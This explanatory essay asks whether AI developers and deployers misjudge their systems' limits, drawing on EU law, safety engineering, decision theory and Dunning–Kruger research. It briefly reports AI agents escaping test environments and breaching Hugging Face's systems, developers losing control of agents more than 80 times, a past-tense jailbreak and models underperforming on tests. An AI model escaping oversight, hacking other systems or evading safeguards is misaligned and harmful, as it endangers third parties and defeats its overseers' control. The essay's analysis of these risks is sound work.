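# How accurately AI developers and deployers judge the limits of what their systems can do

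## The argument and its terms

Anyone who builds or uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to judge what it can do. A hospital that buys software for reading X-rays needs to know which images the software tends to misread. A company about to release a chatbot needs to know whether it could help somebody break into a computer network. People base their protections on these judgements. They decide which outputs a doctor should check again, which requests the chatbot should refuse, and who should get access first. If a judgement is wrong, they may put a protection in the wrong place or not realise they need one.

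According to a short argument, AI developers and deployers will misjudge their systems' limits where mistakes do the most harm. A common-sense reply is that this need not happen. Both depend on what a few terms mean.

### Who judges what

A *developer* is an organisation that builds an AI system or model, and a *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act makes almost the same distinction. It defines a "provider" as one that develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private, non-professional purposes. One company can be both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, counts use inside an organisation as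 deployment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review to which over 100 experts contributed, point out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public.

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A *capability limit* is the boundary between the tasks a system does reliably under stated conditions and those it does not. Transcription software that works in a quiet studio may fail on a bad telephone line, so its limit differs between a radio station and a call centre.

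*Self-assessment* is a party's judgement of its own competence, or of the competence of a system it is responsible for. *Overrating* means believing that a person or system can do more than it can, and *underrating* means believing that it can do less. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the rate of success. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Calibration is separate from skill. A student who is bad at a subject is still well calibrated if she expects to get half the questions wrong and does.

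### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Compensating for a shortcoming requires prior awareness of it.
2. The less competent are less aware of their shortcomings.
3. Developers and deployers judge their systems' limits poorly.

Therefore safeguards will be missing where they are most needed.

Clinicians see something close to the first premise in patients with brain injuries. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people who fail to recognise their own deficits, as 30–50% of patients with moderate to severe injuries do. These patients make less use of compensatory strategies and live less independently, and some go on driving when it is dangerous. Someone who does not believe her memory has got worse has no reason to carry a notebook. This evidence is only suggestive, because injuries that impair self-awareness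 often impair planning and attention too. In one systematic review, 12 of 15 studies found the two problems linked. Some patients may not carry a notebook because they cannot organise themselves to use it.

The word "prior" also needs care. Sigala and colleagues describe one scheme that distinguishes knowing that one has a deficit, noticing a problem as it happens, and foreseeing that one is likely to arise. Putting a safeguard in place before a system's release requires foreseeing the problem, while withdrawing the system after a bad first week requires only noticing it.

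Psychologists have tested for decades whether less competent people know less about their shortcomings, and they still dispute it. The argument depends on this claim less than it seems to. If safeguards require awareness of a system's shortcomings and developers lack that awareness, some safeguards will be missing, whatever is true of incompetent people in general. The psychological claim only gives a reason to expect developers to judge badly, and only if they are "less competent" in the relevant sense. An excellent engineering team can build a weak system, in which case the system's competence is low, but the engineers decide on the safeguards.

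The phrase "most needed" adds another assumption. Developers tend to protect the weak points they know about, so the unprotected ones are mostly those they do not know about. But an unknown limit does harm only if someone's work runs into it. A call centre, for example, does not need a safeguard against its translation software garbling medieval Latin.

Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, made a similar argument in 2025 in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, though it covers unsolved safety problems in general, not only capability limits. Dai argues that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow deployment while problems they can plainly see remain unsolved, but that problems they overlook don't delay it. Several commenters doubted that known problems would prevent deployment. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the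 "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. If the doubters are right, a safeguard requires someone with authority who wants it, as well as awareness of the problem.

### The reassuring reply

According to the reply, developers measure their systems, find the weak points and protect them. This fairly describes what several companies have committed to do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets measurable capability thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* and promises not to deploy models that cross them until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took a similar approach in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a series of capability levels, protections to match each level, and a commitment to pause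 development and deployment if the protections for the next level were not ready in time. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated broadly similar documents in 2025.

Measurement is the weak part. Bengio and colleagues report that many tests do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. Scores can be too high because models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, or too low because models sometimes perform worse in a test than elsewhere. Red teams, groups of people who attack a system to expose its flaws, can miss whole classes of problem, so finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. Safeguards can also fail even when a system's abilities have been measured correctly. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

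A developer that doesn't know exactly where a system's limits are can still take precautions. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. For some decisions, it is enough for developers to recognize that they are uncertain. Safety margins and staged releases rely on similar reasoning.

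The companies have meanwhile been revising their schemes. Anthropic (2026) issued a third version of its policy in February, writing that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years of use. In May OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming system Astra might have reached a critical threshold for hacking ability, and another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One can read the episode as an example of the reply, since the company learned something and changed its rules. But it learned part of this from a break-in, and measurement is meant to identify what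 a system can do before such an incident happens.

### Knowing oneself and knowing one's machine

The claim that companies overrate their machines needs its own evidence. It can't be inferred from findings that people overrate themselves, even though companies consist of people, because people judge themselves differently from how companies judge machines.

In one model of self-awareness that Sigala and colleagues discuss, a person has stored knowledge of her abilities, receives information about how she is doing now, compares the two, and updates the stored knowledge when they disagree. All four parts depend on the same brain, so an injury that impairs her performance may also impair the comparison. A company divides this work among many people and instruments, so a fault in its X-ray software doesn't impair the people testing it. They can examine the software more thoroughly than anyone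 can examine their own judgement, by running it on thousands of scans with known diagnoses, repeating the test a week later, or paying outsiders to do the testing.

The four-part model allows for patients who notice a mistake as it happens but never revise their beliefs about themselves. By loose analogy, a company's support desk may hear about the same failure every day while the product's documentation stays unchanged. Developers also have a financial reason not to delay a release for more testing, since they risk losing customers to a less cautious rival.

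*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's skill at judging other people does not carry over to autonomous systems, which often succeed and fail in ways no person would. For example, someone who hears a colleague explain a difficult contract will assume that the colleague can also count its pages, but the same assumption about a machine may be false. The owner also cannot simply ask the machine, because such systems generally lack a built-in ability to reason about their own competence. Israelsen and colleagues are engineers trying to supply that ability, and they concede that it is hard to tell whether any given assessment of competence is correct.

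Developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this information never leaves the company. Deployers know which cases the system actually receives, whereas developers struggle to keep track of all the ways others use their models. So the knowledge needed to judge a system's limits is often split between two organisations.

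### How an average hides a limit

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to decide whether job applicants hold the required qualifications. Of the 10,000 applications it handles, 9,000 are ordinary and 1,000 come from people who trained abroad, whose certificates follow unfamiliar formats. The system is right on 98% of the ordinary applications and 70% of the unusual ones.

| Applications | Number | Accuracy | Errors |
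|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 98% | 180 |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 70% | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 95.2% | 480 |

The overall figure is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by the share of each type:

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.952$$

The 95.2% accuracy figure is correct, but it misleads an employer who sees nothing else. Applicants who trained abroad submit a tenth of the applications but receive 300 of the 480 wrong decisions, which makes them fifteen times as likely as other applicants to get one.

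An employer can be well calibrated overall and still misjudge its system on each kind of application. Suppose the personnel department assumes a 95.2% chance of a correct decision for every application. Its confidence exactly matches the success rate across all applications, but it overrates the system by 25.2 percentage points on the unusual ones and underrates it by 2.8 points on the ordinary ones. The two errors cancel because the ordinary applications are nine times as numerous.

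Suppose the department has enough staff to recheck 1,000 decisions, and they correct every error they find. If they pick applications at random, they will find about 48 errors and leave 432. If they know to pick applicants who trained abroad, they will find 300 and leave 180. The staffing is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from knowing where the limit lies.

The average also depends on the mix of cases. If the employer starts recruiting overseas and the share of unusual cases rises from 10% to 30%, overall accuracy drops to 89.6%, even though the system has not changed.

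European legislators evidently anticipated this sort of problem. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, which generally include those that filter job applications, *Article 13* requires the provider to tell deployers what accuracy to expect, "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. A vendor that knew about the 70% would have to disclose it. But the duty covers only what the vendor knows or could reasonably foresee, and a vendor that never thought to test foreign certificates separately might sincerely report 95.2%. The duty is also not yet in force for this class of system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent amendments, gives the new starting date as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

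### Errors in both directions

The employer in the example overrates the system where it is weak, so it relies on bad output, rejecting qualified people and interviewing unqualified ones. Underrating a system can leave the safeguards too weak. A developer that wrongly believes its model cannot break into other companies' computers, for example, will test it behind barriers designed for a model without that ability. Overrating tends to produce mistakes that somebody may check, but an ability that nobody suspects can go undetected until the system uses it.

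*The Two Boundaries* (2026) pictures the mismatch as two boundaries, one around every effect a system can produce and the other around every effect its oversight covers. Effects that the system can produce but its oversight does not cover are "ungoverned capability", the region of risk. Rules about things the system cannot do are "governance theater", as when a filter searches an AI agent's outgoing emails for credit card numbers although the agent has no access to any. The picture suits questions of access better than questions of skill. Whether an agent can send email depends on how it was built, but its ability to write a fraudulent email that fools an accountant is a matter of degree, so for skills the first boundary is itself an estimate.

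People can overestimate or underestimate what a system can do, so "be cautious" is incomplete advice. Being cautious means assuming that the system is worse than its test results at useful tasks and better than them at dangerous ones. Sometimes the same ability is both useful and dangerous. For example, a developer may use one model to monitor another for signs of hacking, and the skill that helps the first model detect hacking would help the second one hack. Caution then means assuming that the monitor is less skilled than its test results suggest and that the model it watches is more skilled, even if the two are copies of the same model.

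## Whether protection requires knowing the weakness

The argument's first premise, that compensating for a shortcoming requires prior awareness of it, is plausible for some precautions but not for others. A driver who knows that she sees badly after dark can stop driving at night, while one who has never noticed the problem will carry on. But she can wear a seat belt without knowing of any fault in her driving, because thinking that she might crash is reason enough.

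### Three states of knowledge

People and organisations may know about a particular weakness, know only that they may have weaknesses they haven't identified, or know neither. A *specific safeguard* protects against one particular weakness, which somebody has to identify first. A *general safeguard* works against many weaknesses, including unidentified ones, and people can adopt it even if they only suspect that such weaknesses exist.

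The employer from the earlier example, whose software is wrong about 30% of applicants who trained abroad and 2% of all others, could be in any of these states.

| What the employer knows | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The software misreads foreign certificates | Have a person decide those applications |
| The software may have faults that nobody has found | Recheck a random sample, allow appeals, run the old procedure alongside for a few months |
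| Neither | Nothing on purpose |

Random rechecking caught only about 48 of the 480 errors, compared with 300 for targeted rechecking, but it can also show where errors are concentrated. Of 1,000 decisions picked at random, about 100 will concern applicants who trained abroad, and about 30 of those will be wrong. The other 900 will contain about 18 errors. If the department records whom each error affected, it will see an error rate of 30% for applicants who trained abroad and 2% for the rest, and next month it can send every foreign certificate to a person. A general safeguard can therefore provide the knowledge that a specific one needs. Somebody has to think of sorting the errors by where the applicant trained, but a curious clerk would probably notice that a tenth of the applicants account for 30 of the 48 errors.

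### Protection without awareness

Even an organisation that knows neither thing may have some protection. A hermit crab has a soft abdomen and lives in an empty snail shell, though it presumably doesn't know that its abdomen is vulnerable. Its ancestors that sheltered in shells left more descendants than those that didn't, and the habit spread.

Human customs can arise in a similar way. Cooks in Mesoamerica have soaked maize in lime water or wood ash for thousands of years. This releases niacin, a vitamin that people otherwise absorb poorly from maize. People who eat little except untreated maize can develop pellagra, which can be fatal. Nobody knew about niacin's role until the twentieth century. The cooks probably had other reasons for soaking maize, such as loosening the hulls, but the custom still protected them from pellagra.

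Someone defending the premise could reply that none of this is compensation, because compensating for a weakness means responding to it. That saves the premise by narrowing it, but the narrower premise no longer supports the conclusion that safeguards will be missing, since the maize eaters had a safeguard.

Still, a protection that nobody understands is easy to lose. Europeans had no way of knowing that the soaking prevented pellagra. They took maize home without adopting the practice, and the disease spread among poor people in Spain and northern Italy who lived on maize.

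Trial and error also requires many trials and survivable errors. It can work for the small faults of AI products. If a shop's chatbot keeps annoying customers, the shop loses business and its competitors learn to do things differently. Trial and error works badly for rare disasters. If a careless practice gives a company a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the company has an 82% chance of going twenty years without one, during which the practice will look harmless. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a habit that happened to suit one model may not suit the next.

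### How engineers guard against the unforeseen

Engineers deliberately build general safeguards. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, "safe fail" and procedural safeguards. An earlier essay by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains how several of these principles work.

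Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it. Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that engineers prefer fireproof materials to flammable ones that somebody must keep cool. They have to know that fire is dangerous, but not what might start one. A safety reserve is spare strength. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load engineers expect. A fail-safe device shuts a machine down when something goes wrong, as a valve does when it lets steam out of an overheated boiler. Procedural safeguards are things people do, such as training, maintenance and reporting incidents.

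One of Hansson's examples of a fail-safe device is the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver falls asleep. The driver doesn't have to notice the drowsiness, because the designers knew that drivers sometimes get drowsy. The premise doesn't specify who must be aware of the weakness, and one person's awareness can protect another. A developer that knows its transcription software fails on bad telephone lines can build in a warning, which will help a call centre that has never thought about the problem.

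To explain why engineers need such measures, Hansson starts with a distinction from decision theory, the study of rational choice. People decide under *risk* when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as at a roulette table. They decide under *uncertainty* when they don't know the probabilities, or know them only roughly, as when choosing between two dinner parties. Uncertainty also includes not knowing what the possible outcomes are.

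According to the standard accounts that Hansson cites, safety factors compensate for five sources of failure. Two are heavier loads and weaker materials than the designers foresaw. Engineers can partly describe these with statistics, although they have little data on extreme values. Two probability curves may fit the measured strength of a steel equally well in the middle but differ greatly at the ends, where failures occur. The other three sources are an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, "possibly unknown failure mechanisms" and human error, including errors in the design. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong. An engineer can test samples of steel to work out how much to allow for weak ones, but she has no similar data on mistakes she hasn't noticed.

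In a thought experiment by Hansson, a shipbuilder designs an apparently unsinkable boat. The risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they were expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the analysis gives a one-in-a-million chance of sinking on each voyage. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is badly mistaken, and that the true figure is then one in a hundred. The overall chance of sinking is

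$$0.999 \times 0.000001 + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000011$$

This is eleven times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so increasing the hull's calculated strength would hardly change it.

Hansson's real example is the *Titanic*. Its hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, so people believed it couldn't sink. It carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Everybody in the business knew that ships sink, but confidence in a specific safeguard, the compartments, made a general one, the lifeboats, seem unnecessary.

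### Where margins and backups run out

The advice to allow for mistakes applies to every calculation, so an engineer can't use it to decide how big a safety margin should be, such as whether to double or triple a beam's strength. Bridge builders can draw on long experience of which bridges stood and which fell. The maker of a new kind of machine has less experience to draw on, and a margin that is too small may do harm by making people feel safe. Users can also reduce a margin by taking more risks. Hansson mentions evidence that people whose cars have better brakes drive faster or brake later.

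A margin also protects against fewer kinds of failure than it seems to. Hansson notes that each safety factor typically protects against one mechanism of failure, so a structure may need one factor for bending out of shape and another for metal fatigue. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was strong enough for its traffic, but it collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, when a moderate gale set the deck twisting. Extra strength to carry heavy lorries would not have helped much. Margins are more reliable against unknown causes of a familiar kind of failure than against a kind of failure that nobody has considered. Similarly, a wide margin on an AI developer's test is less reliable if the test measures the wrong ability.

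Backups raise a different problem. Suppose the employer has two people check every decision, one after the other, and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only 1% of the time:

$$0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.01$$

Now suppose that both learned the job from the same handbook, which leaves out certain foreign diplomas, and that this gap accounts for a fifth of each person's misses. Each then misses 2% of all errors because of the handbook, and these are the same errors for both. Each misses another 8% for reasons of her own. The chance that an error gets past both is

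$$0.02 + 0.08 \times 0.08 = 0.0264$$

So 2.64% of errors get through, more than two and a half times as many as the employer expected. The handbook accounts for about three quarters of them. A third checker who learned from the same book would reduce the figure only to about 2.05%, and no number of further checkers could bring it below 2%. Replacing the handbook would do more good, but somebody has to realise that it is the problem.

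Engineers know about this, which is why Hansson's principle calls for *independent* barriers. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury both deep in rock. Copper and clay are so different that whatever corrodes the copper may well leave the clay intact. The plan has more barriers than standard risk analysis would require, but Hansson argues that they are justified because a canister might fail for a reason missing from the calculations.

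The employer can test whether its checkers are independent without knowing what they have in common. It could plant 1,000 wrong decisions in their work and count how many both miss. About 10 would suggest independence, while 26 would suggest a shared cause worth looking for. However, the test covers only the kinds of error the employer has thought of.

### Owning a limitation

People can know about a weakness without acting on it, and philosophers who study intellectual humility have tried to describe what connects the two. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) argue in *Intellectual Humility* that humility consists in paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Proper attention means that a limitation comes to mind when it matters. Owning a limitation involves believing that one has it and that it has bad effects, admitting it to others, caring about it,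 and regretting it without becoming hostile.

On this account, a radiologist might know that she is bad at reading children's X-rays and still lack humility. She might forget it during a busy shift, or remember it and not care, and either way she wouldn't ask a colleague to look. So awareness may be necessary for a specific safeguard, but it isn't enough to produce one.

Critics have called the account too inward-looking, because people also associate humility with how someone treats others. Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, replies that some of these interpersonal qualities belong to other virtues, and that owning one's limitations, properly described, already involves other people. The reply is convincing for the cases that matter here. An organisation that admits a fault only in internal memos has hardly owned it, because its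 customers can't take precautions.

People can also acknowledge their limitations and still overrate their strengths. A surgeon may admit that she is poor at statistics while wrongly believing that she has the steadiest hands in the hospital. Her humility about statistics does not protect her patients from this mistake. This matters because many overrated abilities are limits that people have mistaken for strengths.

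The account can still help people who don't know their specific faults. They can't pay attention to a fault they haven't found, but they can own the intellectual limitation of failing to notice their own faults. A researcher does this when she asks a rival to look for mistakes in her work without knowing what the rival will find.

### Choosing when the list is incomplete

Decision theory deals with whether it makes sense to spend resources on protection against something one can't describe. The usual method starts from a complete list of what might happen. The person gives each possibility a probability and a value, then takes the action with the best average result. Someone with unidentified weaknesses can't write that list. Theorists call this *unawareness*. It differs from ordinary doubt, in which a person has thought of a possibility but doesn't know whether it is true.

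In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, for revising beliefs when a new possibility comes to mind. The rule lowers the probabilities of the old possibilities to make room for the new one, but keeps the ratios between them the same. Suppose a hospital's dictation software keeps making mistakes, and the manager thinks there is a 60% chance that doctors' accents are to blame and a 40% chance that background noise is. A pharmacist then suggests that the software may be confusing drugs with similar names, which the manager had never considered. If the manager gives this explanation a 25% chance, the rule divides the remaining 75% in the old ratio of three to two, so accents get 45% and noise gets 30%.

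The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility may change how the old ones compare. Perhaps the manager suspected accents because most of the mistakes came from one doctor, who has a strong accent. If that doctor also prescribes most of the drugs with similar names, the pharmacist's suggestion would also explain the pattern. The case for accents should then weaken more than the case for noise, and the ratio between them should change.

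This dispute is about what to believe after someone has thought of a new possibility, but a safeguard has to be in place before then. Karni and Vierø later modelled that earlier stage. In their model, a person expects that she may discover outcomes she can't yet imagine. She assigns a probability to making such a discovery and a value to the unimagined outcomes, even though they may not exist. She can then weigh precautions against these outcomes in the ordinary way, and can coherently choose to take some.

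Suppose a developer could spend its first month offering a new model to a few customers only. This would cost $1 million in lost sales. An unforeseen fault would cost $50 million, and the slow start would halve the damage. If $p$ is the probability of such a fault, the slow start pays for itself when

$$p \times 0.5 \times 50 > 1$$

that is, when $p$ is above 4%. The theory doesn't say whether $p$ is 2% or 10%. The developer could consult its own history, and if three of its last twenty releases brought a nasty surprise, 15% would be a reasonable first guess. But a model that is much more capable than earlier ones may bring surprises of a different size, and then the $50 million is a guess too. One may doubt whether putting a price on an outcome that one can't describe means anything at all. Even so, the developer has to decide whether to release slowly, and leaving the unforeseen out of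 the calculation amounts to setting $p$ at zero.

### What a party ought to have known

In negligence cases, courts generally consider what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so a defendant can be at fault for harm she never thought of.

Courts usually ask whether a person should have foreseen the kind of harm, and the exact way it comes about matters less. In a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords in 1963, Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy went exploring, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The workers couldn't reasonably have predicted an explosion, but they could have predicted that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and the Lords held that this was enough for liability. A watchman would have prevented the accident however it came about. In effect, the court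 expected the workers to provide a general safeguard without knowing the specific danger.

European product liability law depends even less on awareness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if nobody proves carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider, among other things, its reasonably foreseeable uses.

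The manufacturer's main protection against liability for unknown faults is the *development-risk defence*, which requires the manufacturer to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. In the Council of the European Union (2024) version, the preamble sets the standard at "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible" and expressly excludes what the company actually knew.

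Suppose a company sells software for reading X-rays without ever having tried it on images from an older type of scanner. The software misses fractures on those images, and a patient suffers lasting injury. Even if the company did not know about the fault, the defence would very probably fail, because anyone could have discovered it by running a few hundred such images through the software. The defence might succeed if the fault appeared only in conditions that no known method of testing could reveal. Many faults in AI systems are easy to demonstrate once somebody thinks of the right test, which leaves developers in a weak position. They may argue that nobody could have been expected to think of the test, and courts will have to decide how much weight to give that argument.

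The relevant knowledge also changes with time. The defence covers the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, and a company that can still send updates has control. On the most natural reading, if researchers publish a way of finding the fault a year after release and the developer is still supplying updates, it can no longer rely on the fact that nobody knew how to find the fault at release.

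Injured people must normally prove that the product was defective, but a court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and they show that a defect is likely. In that case, a patient would not have to work out which scanner images cause the software to make errors. However, the three-year period for bringing a claim starts when the injured person knew the relevant facts or "should reasonably have become aware" of them, so what victims ought to have known also matters.

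The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, wording that the EU settled in a correction published in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Countries have to put the new rules into national law, and not all are ready. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

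Countries may also remove the development-risk defence, making manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. They can keep existing national rules that do this if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. New rules must be limited to specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate.

The directive has large gaps. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. Under the directive, the applicants whose foreign certificates the software misread would get nothing for a lost job, and a company would get nothing if an AI agent broke into its servers. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which could exclude a model still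 in testing. The EU proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes how recent incidents have revived the debate, including over who should be responsible for harm that a system does before its commercial release.

Liability makes it more expensive for a developer not to look for its system's limits, but it doesn't reveal where they are. A developer that suspects it has missed something can respond by testing more widely or buying insurance, but one that believes it has found every fault will see no reason to do either.

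### California's case against OpenAI

A California lawsuit raises the question of what an AI developer should have foreseen during testing. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents the company was testing. He is suing under state law against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

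The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out.

"Ignored" and "missed" describe different failures. A company that ignores a sign knows about the problem and doesn't act, so better knowledge would not have helped. That would support those who doubted Wei Dai's claim that visible problems delay deployment. A company that misses a sign has inadequate monitoring, and monitoring is a general safeguard because it can catch an escape whatever the cause. The complaint can leave open which failure occurred at this stage, but anyone using the case as evidence for or against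 the first premise has to decide.

According to Boone, OpenAI said that its agents had used a previously unknown vulnerability. The attack could still have been foreseeable. As with the boy and the lamp, a developer can foresee that an agent with hacking skills may find a way out of a test environment, even if the developer can't foresee which way. The complaint's strongest material on this point is its claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How much that proves depends on how many of those incidents happened before July and how serious they were. Events also tend to seem more foreseeable after they have happened.

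OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the reports it has published since July and to stronger safeguards. The reply may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also weakens any argument that nobody could have foreseen the problem. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

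### The premise corrected

The first premise is true of specific safeguards and false of protection in general. A more accurate version would be:

1. Protecting against a particular weakness on purpose requires somebody to know of it. Protecting against unidentified weaknesses requires only that somebody accept that there may be some, but such protection is hard to size and may miss kinds of failure that nobody has considered. Where failures are frequent and survivable, protection can also develop without anybody's awareness.

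A developer that misjudges its system's limits will lack some specific safeguards, but it can still have general ones. If it is confident in its judgement, as the people who equipped the *Titanic* were, it will probably go without those too. The argument therefore needs evidence about how confident people are in their judgements, as well as how often those judgements are wrong.

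## How accurately people judge their own ability

The second premise, that less competent people are less aware of their shortcomings, is commonly known as the *Dunning–Kruger effect*. The name refers both to the pattern that people who do worst on a test tend to overrate themselves the most, and to an explanation for it. According to this explanation, called the *dual-burden account*, people need the same skills to do a task well and to notice when they do it badly. For example, a student who doesn't know the rules of grammar writes faulty sentences and doesn't see the faults when she rereads them, because she would need to know the rules to recognize them.

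Researchers easily reproduce the pattern in which low scorers seem overconfident, but they have disagreed about its explanation for more than twenty years. If the pattern appears only because of how researchers calculate the results, it doesn't support the premise that incompetence keeps people from recognizing it.

### The Cornell experiments

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reported four studies of Cornell University undergraduates. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The other studies tested students on logic questions from a guide to the American law school entrance exam, on English grammar and on card puzzles. Students also estimated their own ability as a percentile, where 50 meant average and 99 meant the top.

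| Test | Students | Bottom quarter's average score (percentile) | Bottom quarter's estimate of its ability (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12th | 58th |
| Logic | 45 | 12th | 68th |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13th | 55th |

The weakest logic students also overestimated how many of the 20 questions they had got right. On average, they thought they had got 14.2 right but got 9.6. Students in the top quarter underestimated their ability, putting it at the 74th percentile when they scored at the 86th. The groups were small, with only eleven students in the bottom quarter for logic.

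Kruger and Dunning suspected that the best students wrongly assumed their classmates were as good as they were. Some weeks after the grammar test, they asked students from the top and bottom quarters to mark five other students' papers. The strong students then raised their estimates of their own ranking, presumably because they had seen how many mistakes other people made. The weak students did not lower theirs. They also marked less accurately. The correlation between their marks and the true scores averaged 0.37, compared with 0.66 for the strong students, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This fits the dual-burden account, since someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar should have trouble judging anyone's sentences.

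Kruger and Dunning expected the effect only where doing a task and judging it draw on the same knowledge, and where people know enough to come up with some answer. Golf doesn't meet the first condition, because a golfer can know exactly how to hit a ball and still hit it badly. Hardly anyone overrates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs, because most people know too little Slovenian to meet the second.

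### What a short lesson changed

The fourth study was an experiment on the cause. In one of its puzzles, students saw four cards showing A, 7, B and 4, and had to choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. Nothing on the other side of the 7 could break it, though turning that card over is tempting. The 37 students in the bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten, but thought they had solved 5.5.

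Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of the students a short written lesson on testing such rules, while the others spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Everyone then went back over their ten answers and marked each as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who had taken the lesson marked an average of 9.3 answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for students without the lesson. Those who had taken the lesson also lowered their average estimate of how many puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while the others raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

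Because the lesson was randomly assigned, it very probably caused the difference. People who learn how to do a task can find mistakes they couldn't find before, as the dual-burden account predicts.

It is less clear how far this extends to other tasks. Students without the lesson would have marked about five answers correctly by tossing a coin, so their 3.5 was worse than chance. They evidently had a wrong idea of how to test a rule, and used it both to solve the puzzles and to mark them. Many failures don't come from a wrong idea like this. Someone who has forgotten the capital of Mongolia, for example, usually knows that she is guessing. The lesson also taught students how to solve the same puzzles they were about to mark, so they had something close to an answer key.

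### How luck can look like overconfidence

The simplest objection to the pattern is that luck alone can produce it. If 100 equally able students take a test with 20 questions, and each knows she has an even chance of getting any question right, each will estimate her score at 10. Luck will still spread the scores out, so that the lowest quarter average about 7 and the highest about 13. When a researcher sorts the students by score, the lowest quarter will seem to overrate themselves by nearly three questions and the highest will seem to underrate themselves by as much, even though every student judged her ability perfectly.

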